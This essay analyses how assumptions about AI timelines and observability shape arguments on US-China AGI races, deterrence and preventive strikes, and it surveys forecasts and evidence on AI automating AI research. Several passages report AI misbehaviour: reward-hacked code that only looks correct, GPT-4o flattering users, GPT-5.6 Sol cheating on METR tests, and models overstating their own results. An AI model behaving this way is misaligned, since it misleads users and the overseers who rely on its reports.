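# Timing and observability assumptions in analyses of AI races and deterrence

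## The two assumptions and the ideas needed to follow them

Analysts of international security have begun to ask what would happen if two rival states, such as the United States and China, raced to build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These are old questions about arms races, deterrence and arms control, but any answer also depends on two assumptions about AI itself. The first is about timing, which covers when the decisive capabilities arrive and how fast things move afterwards. The second is about observability, which is how accurately and how quickly one state can tell what another's AI programme has, can do and is doing.

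Suppose a government receives an intelligence report that its rival has automated AI research, so that AI systems now design, run and interpret the experiments that produce the next generation of systems. If the government expects ten years to pass before this work yields anything dangerous, it can check the report, fund its own laboratories and open negotiations, and a mistake would do little harm. If it expects six months, it has to decide almost at once whether to speed up, bargain or try to stop the rival. The choice depends just as much on the quality of the report. With a solid report and a ten-year horizon, the government has good reason to invest. The choice is hard when the report is doubtful and the horizon is six months, because waiting for better evidence may use up all the available time, while acting on a false report could start a needless war.

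Jacob Stokes led the work on *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to the Azernews article *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes argues in it that the US government should start working out what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures against Chinese AI. These measures range from espionage to bombing data centres, which Stokes calls the most dangerous option. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a researcher at RAND, an American policy research organisation, finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Part of the difficulty is that there is no obvious threshold for deciding when to attack.

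### The capabilities at stake

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most important cognitive tasks at or above human level, though authors put the threshold in different places. CNAS uses the common definition, human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller also requires that the AI be able to improve itself and create new applications on its own. The choice of definition affects dates, because AGI as CNAS defines it could arrive years before anything that shifts the balance of power. Mueller's definition already includes the ability that enthusiasts expect to bring explosive growth soon afterwards.

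Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, calls this kind of wording "more of a placeholder than a definition", since nobody can describe abilities that nobody can yet conceive of. Fearon prefers to ask what such a system could not do. For instance, if a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence could not predict the choice before the order goes out.

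Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. It matters to both assumptions because its supply helps set the pace of progress and because big data centres are easier to observe than software.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A lead of six months may or may not qualify; that depends on what the leader can do in those months. Mueller lists four things that AGI's advocates expect a leading state to gain:

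- offensive military and cyber power that other states cannot defend against
- defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike
- economic growth explosive enough to transform the distribution of power
- tools for manipulating the politics of other countries

Fearon doubts that any of this would let the leader dominate a nuclear-armed state. The leader would need a first strike that reliably destroys that state's arsenal or a near-perfect defence against it, and Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either. Some analyses leave the advantage they describe undefined, including *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI that discusses when a small lead would bring "decisive advantage".

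### Why satisfied states may still race

No world authority can hold states to their promises, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how this can push states to compete even when they only want to keep what they have. The security dilemma is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off anyone's trade. Before the First World War, the British saw Germany's new fleet as a threat to them and often overlooked that German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British navy.

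The response to the CNAS report followed the same pattern. From Washington, plans to strike Chinese data centres can look like a precaution against a dangerous Chinese lead. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treated them as a threat and warned that such ideas might become official policy. The exchange is a small example, since neither a think tank nor a newspaper commentary sets its government's policy, but it took only a few days.

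Whether two such states can hold back depends partly on whether each wants to get ahead or only fears falling behind. Game theory has a simple model for each case. The tables below give each state 4 points for its best outcome and 1 for its worst, following the order of preference that Jervis gives. State A's points come first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
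| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing earns A one point more whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B holds back, 2 instead of 1 if B races). B faces the same payoffs, so both race and end with 2 each, although both could have had 3. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum with similar reasoning about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain or only Russia built a line, the country that built it would gain an advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be gone. The memorandum did not mention that neither might build.

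States that expect to play this game repeatedly have more reason for restraint, because each can respond in the next round if the other races. There is no next round in a race that one side could win for good, which is one reason the size of a possible lead matters so much.

| Coordination game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The coordination game comes from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. The hunters catch the stag only if everyone stays at their post. All of them prefer stag to rabbit, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will chase a rabbit does better to chase one too. A's best choice therefore depends on what A believes about B. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back, and suppose the points measure amounts rather than just rank the outcomes. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1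 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so A does better to hold back whenever *p* is above one half. Evidence that B will probably hold back can therefore end this kind of race. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence doesn't change A's best choice, because racing is worth one point more at every value of *p*.

The threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose that if A alone held back, B would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that A rates this outcome at −5 instead of 1. Holding back is then worth 9*p* − 5, and A should race unless *p* exceeds seven eighths. Jervis regards the loss from being exploited as the strongest driver of the security dilemma.

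Shared dangers, however, could create conditions for cooperation, according to *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which models the AGI race as a series of games and adds risks such as misuse and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend). The tables show one way this could happen. If the danger of accidents cuts the reward for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, each state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game.

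### Threats, attacks and inspections

Deterring an opponent means persuading it not to act. Deterrence by denial makes the act look unlikely to succeed, while deterrence by punishment threatens penalties afterwards. The Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025) dates this pair of definitions to 1960. A state relies on denial when it spreads its AI work over many hardened data centres, and on punishment when it promises to retaliate for any strike on them. Proposals to threaten sabotage if a rival makes a bid for dominance also rely at least partly on punishment.

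Mueller points to a weakness in each approach. Denial works poorly against very cheap attacks, including some on AI programmes, because even a tiny chance of success makes them worth trying. Punishment requires the victim to know who attacked, but a cyberattack or quiet sabotage may conceal this.

Strategists also distinguish two reasons for striking first. RAND's *Striking First* (2006) defines a preemptive attack as one motivated by the belief that the enemy is about to attack. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the classic example. A preventive attack aims to fight sooner rather than later, usually because the balance of power is moving in the enemy's favour, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually rejects preventive ones. Bombing data centres to keep a rival from reaching AGI would be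 preventive, because the rival is not about to attack. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, nevertheless calls this kind of attack "preemptive war" in Kreps and colleagues, and the Global Times commentary uses the term "preemptive strike".

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, visit nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Brundage proposes a comparable system for AI, with compute as a main component, and any agreement to pause AI development would need a similar system. In the coordination game, inspection can raise *p*. Jervis adds that inspectors can relieve immediate worries and warn of coming dangers, but even a perfect system cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later.

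### Three dials

Timing and observability are separate assumptions, so an author can change one without changing the other. Progress may be fast and visible, or slow and hidden.

The timing assumption covers several quantities. The arrival date is when anyone first reaches a stated capability. The transition period is the time from AI that automates AI research to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. A government might correctly expect automated AI research in two years and still not know whether the transition will take a month or a decade.

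Pruet and colleagues argue that a state which believes it has time to respond is less likely to attack early. They imagine two states, one permanently behind the other. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, the weaker state loses by attacking and can accept the result of waiting. If AI improves in a jump that quickly brings decisive advantage, the weaker state has a much stronger reason to attack before the jump.

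Observability also depends on what a state is trying to observe, and a state may know more about a rival's hardware than about its research. Brundage thinks that states can already make informed estimates of how much compute others possess, but that verifying what they use it for is much harder. Pruet and colleagues warn that outsiders may find it essentially impossible to detect a rival's advance inside a small data centre.

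The assumptions about timing and observability together determine the response window, the time in which a state can still act usefully on a rival's advance. If decisive capability follows the automation of research by twelve months, and the other state needs eight months to detect and confirm the automation, that state has four months to respond. If progress is twice as fast and detection does not improve, decisive capability arrives after six months, two months before confirmation, which leaves no time to respond. Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would be safer, and any judgment on that question requires assumptions about both timing and observability.

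How much timing and observability matter depends on how decisive a lead would be. This question was central to the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two camps could have agreed on when the Soviet Union would have the bomb, and on how much American intelligence could learn about it, and still have disagreed about the programme. Burdette and Demelash make the importance of a lead an explicit condition in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asks whether states might be tempted into war if futurists are right that AGI will radically alter the balance of power.

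All three factors affect the decision to strike first. RAND names two variables that make such an attack attractive: the certainty that the enemy will otherwise attack, and the advantage of moving first. That certainty depends heavily on observability, though observing a laboratory can't fully reveal a government's intentions. The advantage of moving first depends on how soon power will shift and how far.

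An argument may need a different assumption from the one its author states. Fearon writes that the case for nuclear deterrence surviving AGI does not depend critically on how soon AGI arrives. But much of that case rests on countermeasures, such as isolating command systems more rigorously from outside networks, multiplying decoys and hiding weapons in new places. These take time, and Fearon concedes that delays could matter if AGI improved the targeting of conventional weapons. The argument does not need to assume when AGI will arrive, but wherever existing forces fall short, it needs a response window long enough for defenders to adapt.

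Mueller's case is nearly the reverse. Mueller expects no AGI before the 2030s and expects economies and armed forces to take more than a few years after that to absorb it, but argues that deterrence depends less on the actual pace than on what leaders believe the pace to be. Most of the argument would therefore still hold if the forecast proved wrong. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) go further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommending measures meant to avert disaster whatever course the technology takes, although the resilience they want also takes time to build.

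CNAS declines to judge whether or when AGI will emerge. Planning a strike on Chinese data centres does not require that judgment, but a president who ordered one as a defensive measure would have to believe that Chinese AGI was close, that the intelligence reports were sound and that AGI would give China a decisive lead.

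## How published analyses differ

On 24 September 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published a collection of five papers on the AGI race (Kreps and colleagues). The editors let the authors choose their own definitions of AGI, a race and stability. The authors also made their own assumptions about timing and observability, and they differed widely on both.

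| Author | Arrival date | What rivals can see | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah Kreps | 15 to 30 years away, with partial forerunners sooner | Moderate transparency: test results, the scale of training and similar signals | A fast, visible race is safer than a long, murky one |
| Miles Brundage | End of 2027, for AGI and superintelligence that work only on computers | Intermediate transparency by default: rough amounts of compute, but not its use | Unrestrained competition will probably lead to a crisis |
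| James Fearon | No date | No general assumption | AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence, so panic about coming second is misplaced |
| Karl Mueller | Not before the 2030s, then more than a few years of integration | Outsiders can hardly track progress with any precision | Deterrence can still prevent attacks on AI programmes, but it depends on what leaders believe |
| Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe | Five to ten years away, around the early to mid-2030s | Breakthroughs are fairly visible, but military uses can hide behind commercial ones | Limits on AI itself won't work, so leading states and companies should keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI |

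Fearon is the only one who gives no date. Vaynman and Volpe give one but say their analysis doesn't depend strongly on it. Forecasters also tend to revise their dates. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that several forecasters moved their median dates later during 2025, before two of them published a major update in April 2026.

Different definitions explain little of the disagreement between Brundage and Kreps. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps has in mind an AGI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields, above all in strategy and diplomacy. But people do most of that work on computers, so if Brundage is right, something very like Kreps's AGI should exist by the end of 2027.

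Kreps and Brundage differ more on observability than they appear to. Kreps assumes that governments and rival companies can follow what AI systems can do, whereas Brundage assumes only rough knowledge of how much compute others have.

### The danger of a long wait

Kreps traces the security dilemma to uncertainty, because states that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive tend to assume the worst. They may also come to fear that waiting will leave them facing a stronger enemy. Kreps thinks AI makes this worse because its progress depends on datasets, private code and private computing clusters, which nobody can count the way they count missiles. Companies also lead much of the work, on schedules that may not suit their governments, so a commercial misstep could start a crisis that no government intended.

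For Kreps, the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when everybody knows that powerful AI is coming but nobody knows how close anyone else is. Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The example is awkward for her case because the decisive technology, the atomic bomb, arrived in 1945. All of these crises came later, when the two countries were still uncertain about each other.

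Kreps also argues that AGI, unlike a bomb, could help leaders understand each other. She expects it to work as a forecasting tool that could estimate the economic effects of sanctions, the domestic consequences of a blockade or the chance that a proxy conflict would escalate. Governments and companies would run their own systems but agree on common protocols for testing them and presenting results. If rivals' systems gave even roughly similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

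Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not reliably predict whether the United States and China will go to war in a given year, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. He adds that there is so little relevant data that governments would struggle to tell a good forecast from a misleading one. Mueller likewise expects decisions to go to war to be among the hardest things for AGI to predict. Kreps accepts that AI systems will make errors and that governments may trust them too much. She recommends that armed forces start testing these systems early and agree on how to handle known faults.

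The first half of the argument does not depend on AGI forecasting anything, but it does require faster development to shorten the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the annual risk. If each year of ambiguity carries a 1% chance of war, the chance of at least one war is about 18% over 20 years (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 10% over ten. If racing cuts the wait from 20 years to ten but doubles the annual risk to 2%, the total is back at 18%, and if it triples the annual risk, the total is 26%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

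### The danger of haste

In these terms, Brundage argues that speed greatly raises the annual risk. He bases his early date on two observations. First, large neural networks trained with a lot of computing power and data have beaten systems that relied on hand-written human knowledge. Second, developers have begun to train these networks by trial and error on hard problems so they can go beyond human examples, and this newer method still had plenty of room to grow in 2025.

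The same methods make AI hard to control, because the training data is too large for people to review and researchers struggle to understand what happens inside the systems. Trial and error can also reward the wrong behavior. Some coding systems, for example, produce code that looks to the user like a solution but doesn't solve the problem. Making AI safe and secure therefore takes time, and a company that takes the time may lose its lead.

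Brundage offers several pieces of evidence that companies already cut corners:

- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy stating that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.
- Outside testers had got a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.
- RAND researchers judged the leading companies to be years away from reliable protection against skilled state hackers, although the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years.

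Brundage accepts that companies test faster partly because they have become better at testing, but argues that better testing should also lead them to fix more of the known or easily discovered faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. This is fair evidence about companies competing for customers, but weaker evidence about governments, which have different reasons for both haste and caution.

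Brundage expects haste to make four kinds of crisis more likely. One is a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other and escalate before people can step in, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. A state might also attack to stop a rival's AI programme. Terrorists or other small groups might use AI for a biological attack or a cyberattack, and developers might lose control of an AI system altogether.

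Brundage points out that the Cold War rivals had many years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction, hold talks and build some confidence in each other before they reached a fairly stable balance. With AI, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. He proposes common safety and security standards, with ways to verify them and incentives to comply, but he thinks work on these is advancing more slowly than AI. On this view, the problem is the speed of AI relative to governance, so governments could reduce it by slowing AI or by speeding up governance.

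### What AGI would have to do to end nuclear deterrence

Brundage worries that a state might attack if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that AGI is very unlikely to give a state that ability.

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army to threaten the enemy's population with destruction. A nuclear-armed state can destroy cities without winning a battle, so a weak state can deter a strong one. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, where size and strength matter less and the side that will accept a higher risk of nuclear escalation can outbid the other.

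AGI could make a country enormously rich, or give it excellent drones, and still not let it conquer a nuclear-armed rival. The country would first have to remove the rival's ability to retaliate, which means finding and destroying submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only about 37% of the time. A careful attacker would improve those odds by building in backups, though the defender could reduce them by adding decoys.

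Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker who missed even one submarine would probably not achieve a meaningful victory.

Fearon considers two other routes. A cyberattack might disable a state's nuclear command systems, but the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A perfect missile shield would have to cope with decoys and stop missiles that change course unpredictably, and a state could still smuggle a bomb in or send it by sea. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence.

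One can always imagine an AGI that overcomes each of these obstacles in turn. Fearon calls this "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AGI could do anything physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI work everywhere at once. Racing would make little sense, because people could not trust even their own government with such powers. He concedes that he has no answer if AGI could control the minds of generals or leaders, although he considers this unlikely.

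If Fearon is right, timing and observability matter much less. A state that misjudges a rival's arrival date by five years, or misses an important advance, still has its nuclear deterrent, so it has little reason to bomb a laboratory on doubtful evidence. But the argument covers only the survival and vital interests of nuclear-armed states. Better targeting could still help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear deterrence also does little about individuals and small groups with biological weapons, which Fearon considers a bigger danger than a war between great powers, and Brundage largely agrees.

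### The same arguments under other assumptions

Kreps describes observability in two ways. She writes that AI worsens the security dilemma because it "lacks visible indicators", but for the sake of the argument she assumes moderate transparency. These are consistent if the first describes the present and the second what governments could achieve by tracking compute, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. In that case, transparency has to come before acceleration, or at least along with it. Kreps acknowledges that opening up poses a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that does so while its rival stays closed may fall behind. She hopes that rivals can open up in small, verifiable steps because both want to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

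Some evidence suggests that transparency is still low. In a later paper, Brundage et al. (2026) warned that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Those claims differ from claims about capability, but a foreign government would hardly get better access than independent experts at home.

If transparency stays low while development speeds up, AGI arrives sooner, but nobody outside the successful laboratory can be sure that it has arrived. There may be no clear moment to detect, since *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds no obvious threshold. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on a RAND crisis exercise in which players had to judge whether claims about China's AGI timeline and an American company's AGI were true. The organisers wrote this uncertainty into the scenario, so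 the exercise can't show that real leaders would face it, but it illustrates how Kreps's ambiguous period could continue after somebody announces AGI. Kreps's conclusion no longer holds in this case, because faster development does not bring the clarity that was supposed to justify it.

Transparency might reduce the risk of war more than speed would. The earlier example assumed a 1% annual risk. If transparency cuts this to 0.2%, a visible race lasting 20 years carries a total risk of about 4%, compared with about 10% for a hidden race lasting ten. These figures are also invented, but anyone who agrees with Kreps that uncertainty is the main danger should expect transparency to reduce the annual risk considerably. Her premises therefore support transparency more strongly than they support acceleration.

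Her conclusion also depends on how far away AGI is. If it were only two years away, as Brundage believed in 2025, halving the wait would lower the chance of war by only about one percentage point, assuming a 1% annual risk.

Some of Brundage's argument would be much weaker on a 20-year horizon, with AGI arriving around 2045. Companies would have time to improve their security, and states would have time to develop and negotiate verification, which took years for past arms control agreements. Brundage thinks that catastrophes can still be prevented if vigorous action comes soon, but action would be less urgent with 20 years to go.

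Even if AGI didn't arrive until 2045, companies would still feel pressure to cut corners, because that pressure comes from close competition. Two companies a few months apart in 2044 would have the same reasons to skimp on testing as two companies in 2025. Some dangers could also come before AGI. Brundage argues that a model only has to be "good enough" to help design a pathogen, and such a model could appear long before 2045.

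If AI improved steadily over those 20 years, governments could learn from small accidents and adapt. If it improved slowly for 18 years and then leapt ahead in two, they would still face the crisis Brundage describes, only later, and they would be better prepared only if they had used the time well. Brundage notes that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis, 17 years after the first atomic bombs, to get nuclear hotlines built. So over a long horizon, his prediction of a likely crisis becomes a warning about what happens if governments waste the time.

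Fearon's argument has the opposite weakness, since it is robust to a change of date but less robust to very rapid progress. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who broadly shares his view, told 80,000 Hours that a "fast takeoff", meaning a very rapid jump in AI capabilities, could really change the calculation about nuclear deterrence. Defenders also can't use a response window if they don't know there is something to respond to. A secret breakthrough in tracking submarines would leave them exposed even if AI in general were advancing slowly.

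Winter-Levy says that at times between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. The United States never used this advantage to attack, which fits Fearon's belief that leaders would want far more certainty than a temporary advantage can offer. The precedent is only partial, because tracking submarines well is still a long way from being able to destroy an entire arsenal.

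### Which disagreements evidence could settle

The arrival date and what rivals can see are both questions of fact. The first will be settled in time, but the answer to the second may change during the race. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to keep publicising breakthroughs because they have strong commercial reasons to. The editors of the collection raise the possibility that competition will instead make transparency less likely. If so, faster races would tend to be less visible, and the fast, open race that Kreps recommends may be hard to achieve. Researchers could study this by checking whether developers disclose less as competition increases.

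Kreps and Brundage disagree about the effects of speed, and would still disagree if both accepted that AGI will arrive in 2035 and that governments can follow progress reasonably well. Kreps would want to shorten the wait, while Brundage would expect haste to cause accidents and attacks. There has been no earlier AGI race to show which effect is larger.

Fearon and Brundage could both be right, despite their apparent disagreement. Fearon's claim is mainly about what AGI could do to a nuclear-armed state, while Brundage's account of how a war might start only requires leaders to believe that a rival is close to a decisive capability. Mueller's analysis also centres on beliefs. Fearon does consider a premeditated nuclear strike unlikely even if leaders think their chances have improved, but a covert attack on a data centre is much less drastic. If both are right, states might fight over an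 advantage that AGI would not provide.

Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman also vary their assumptions in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay reposted by Kritik Bakis. They ask three questions with two possible answers each, which gives eight possible worlds. One question is whether followers can easily catch up. If they can, Sullivan and Feldman argue, the United States should concentrate on spreading its AI systems abroad before its rivals spread theirs. If catching up is hard, it should put more effort into protecting the hardware, skills and other foundations of its lead.

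The other authors also consider how large an advantage a lead brings. Vaynman and Volpe say explicitly that their proposal requires the first state with AGI not to gain a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its adversaries. If it did, the temptation to cheat could be too strong for any agreement to hold, even if the authors were right about when breakthroughs will happen and how visible they will be.

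## When capabilities arrive and how far apart the rivals are

People who talk about AI "timelines" may mean any of four quantities, and an analyst could get any one of them right and the other three wrong. Suppose American laboratories automate AI research in January 2028 and build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field by July 2029. The arrival date of automated research is then January 2028, and the transition period is 18 months. If Chinese laboratories reach both points six months later, the calendar lag is six months. If the American armed forces take until July 2033 to make much use of the new systems, the delay between capability and military power is four years.

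These quantities also affect different decisions. The date a capability arrives determines how much a government can prepare, and the transition period determines how long there is to bargain or adapt once automation has begun. The distance between the rivals limits how far the leader can slow down. The delay before a capability becomes usable power determines how soon a lead in the laboratory could harm anyone.

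### Arrival dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, tracks three milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher can take over AI research. Top-expert-dominating AI, which the group also calls AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

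Forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates much earlier in 2026. In April, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Eli Lifland moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the group's new forecasts and mostly agrees with their direction, but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 slightly below 50%.

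Others expect a longer wait. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dropped his earlier view that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil gave much later dates in a debate that Patel published the same month. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, bases its date on a deliberately simple model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model.

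| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | Probably during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
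| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | Around 2032 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Kreps, September 2025 | AGI | 15 to 30 years away |

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The forecasts differ partly because they date different milestones, and automating AI research is a smaller step than automating everything. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, so even a government that fully accepted Erdil's forecast would have to plan for both early and late dates.

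Small changes in a model can shift its forecasts by many years. The AI Futures Project originally extrapolated METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. METR found that changing one parameter, which controls whether that trend speeds up, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

By August the group preferred another method, which it explains in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). It estimates how many times faster software engineers work with AI, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. If the present speed-up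 is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like the lowest plausible value, the growth takes 44 months and the date is spring 2030. The result still depends on the trend continuing, but an error in today's speed-up now shifts the date by two years instead of twenty.

Arrival dates matter most to proposals that need years of groundwork. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises one of these, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement, called Plan A. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. The group now expects AI that can take over AI research about two years before the agreement is due. If that forecast is right, something else has to slow development before the agreement. If Erdil's median forecast is right, 2029 would be early enough.

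### Whether AI can do AI research

Much of the November shift rests on a single METR report about Anthropic, a leading American AI company. METR spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

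Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but progress had only doubled. Either the staff overestimated their gains or something besides their labour limits the pace, such as experiments that have to wait for chips. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, although outsiders can't check its reasoning for this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish and that METR's own team disagreed about some of the findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by arguing that explaining the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown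 Calls*, 2026).

Human researchers still direct this work, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of that ability by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets an AI teach itself from its previous mistakes. The models could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, and Epoch compared their improvement with the human technique's.

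OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method. This problem with the design will persist, because the newest models are the most likely to have been exposed to any technique worth testing. The test also covers only one invention, so a low score could partly reflect an unlucky choice.

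*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies with unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. The article argues that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks whose success is easy to check, unlike much real research.

Ramez Naam makes a related criticism of the forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, Naam finds that it handles much shorter tasks there than benchmark trends imply. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* had projected. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so the results don't directly contradict METR's.

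All of this is consistent with AI making human researchers much faster without yet being able to replace them. The difference matters to a rival government because a laboratory that doubles its pace with humans in charge can bring the arrival date closer, but the transition period starts only when the humans are no longer needed. OpenAI aims to reach that point by March 2028 with a fully automated AI researcher, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*.

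### Brundage's forecasts so far

In 2025 Brundage wrote in Kreps and colleagues that AI would likely be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and mathematics by the end of that year, which has now passed.

This was wrong for coding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's results for one of the best models of late 2025. The model completed about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, which was a record. But its success rate reached 80% only on tasks that take a person about 27 minutes, and failing one in five tasks of that length would be a poor record for a human programmer.

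AI coding ability improved quickly afterwards but became harder to measure. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often in METR's tests that METR could not settle on a score. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also concluded that the model did not make fully automated AI research possible.

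Brundage's forecast for mathematics came much closer, though it was about a year early. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Nothing on this scale had happened by the end of 2025. Mowshowitz adds in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

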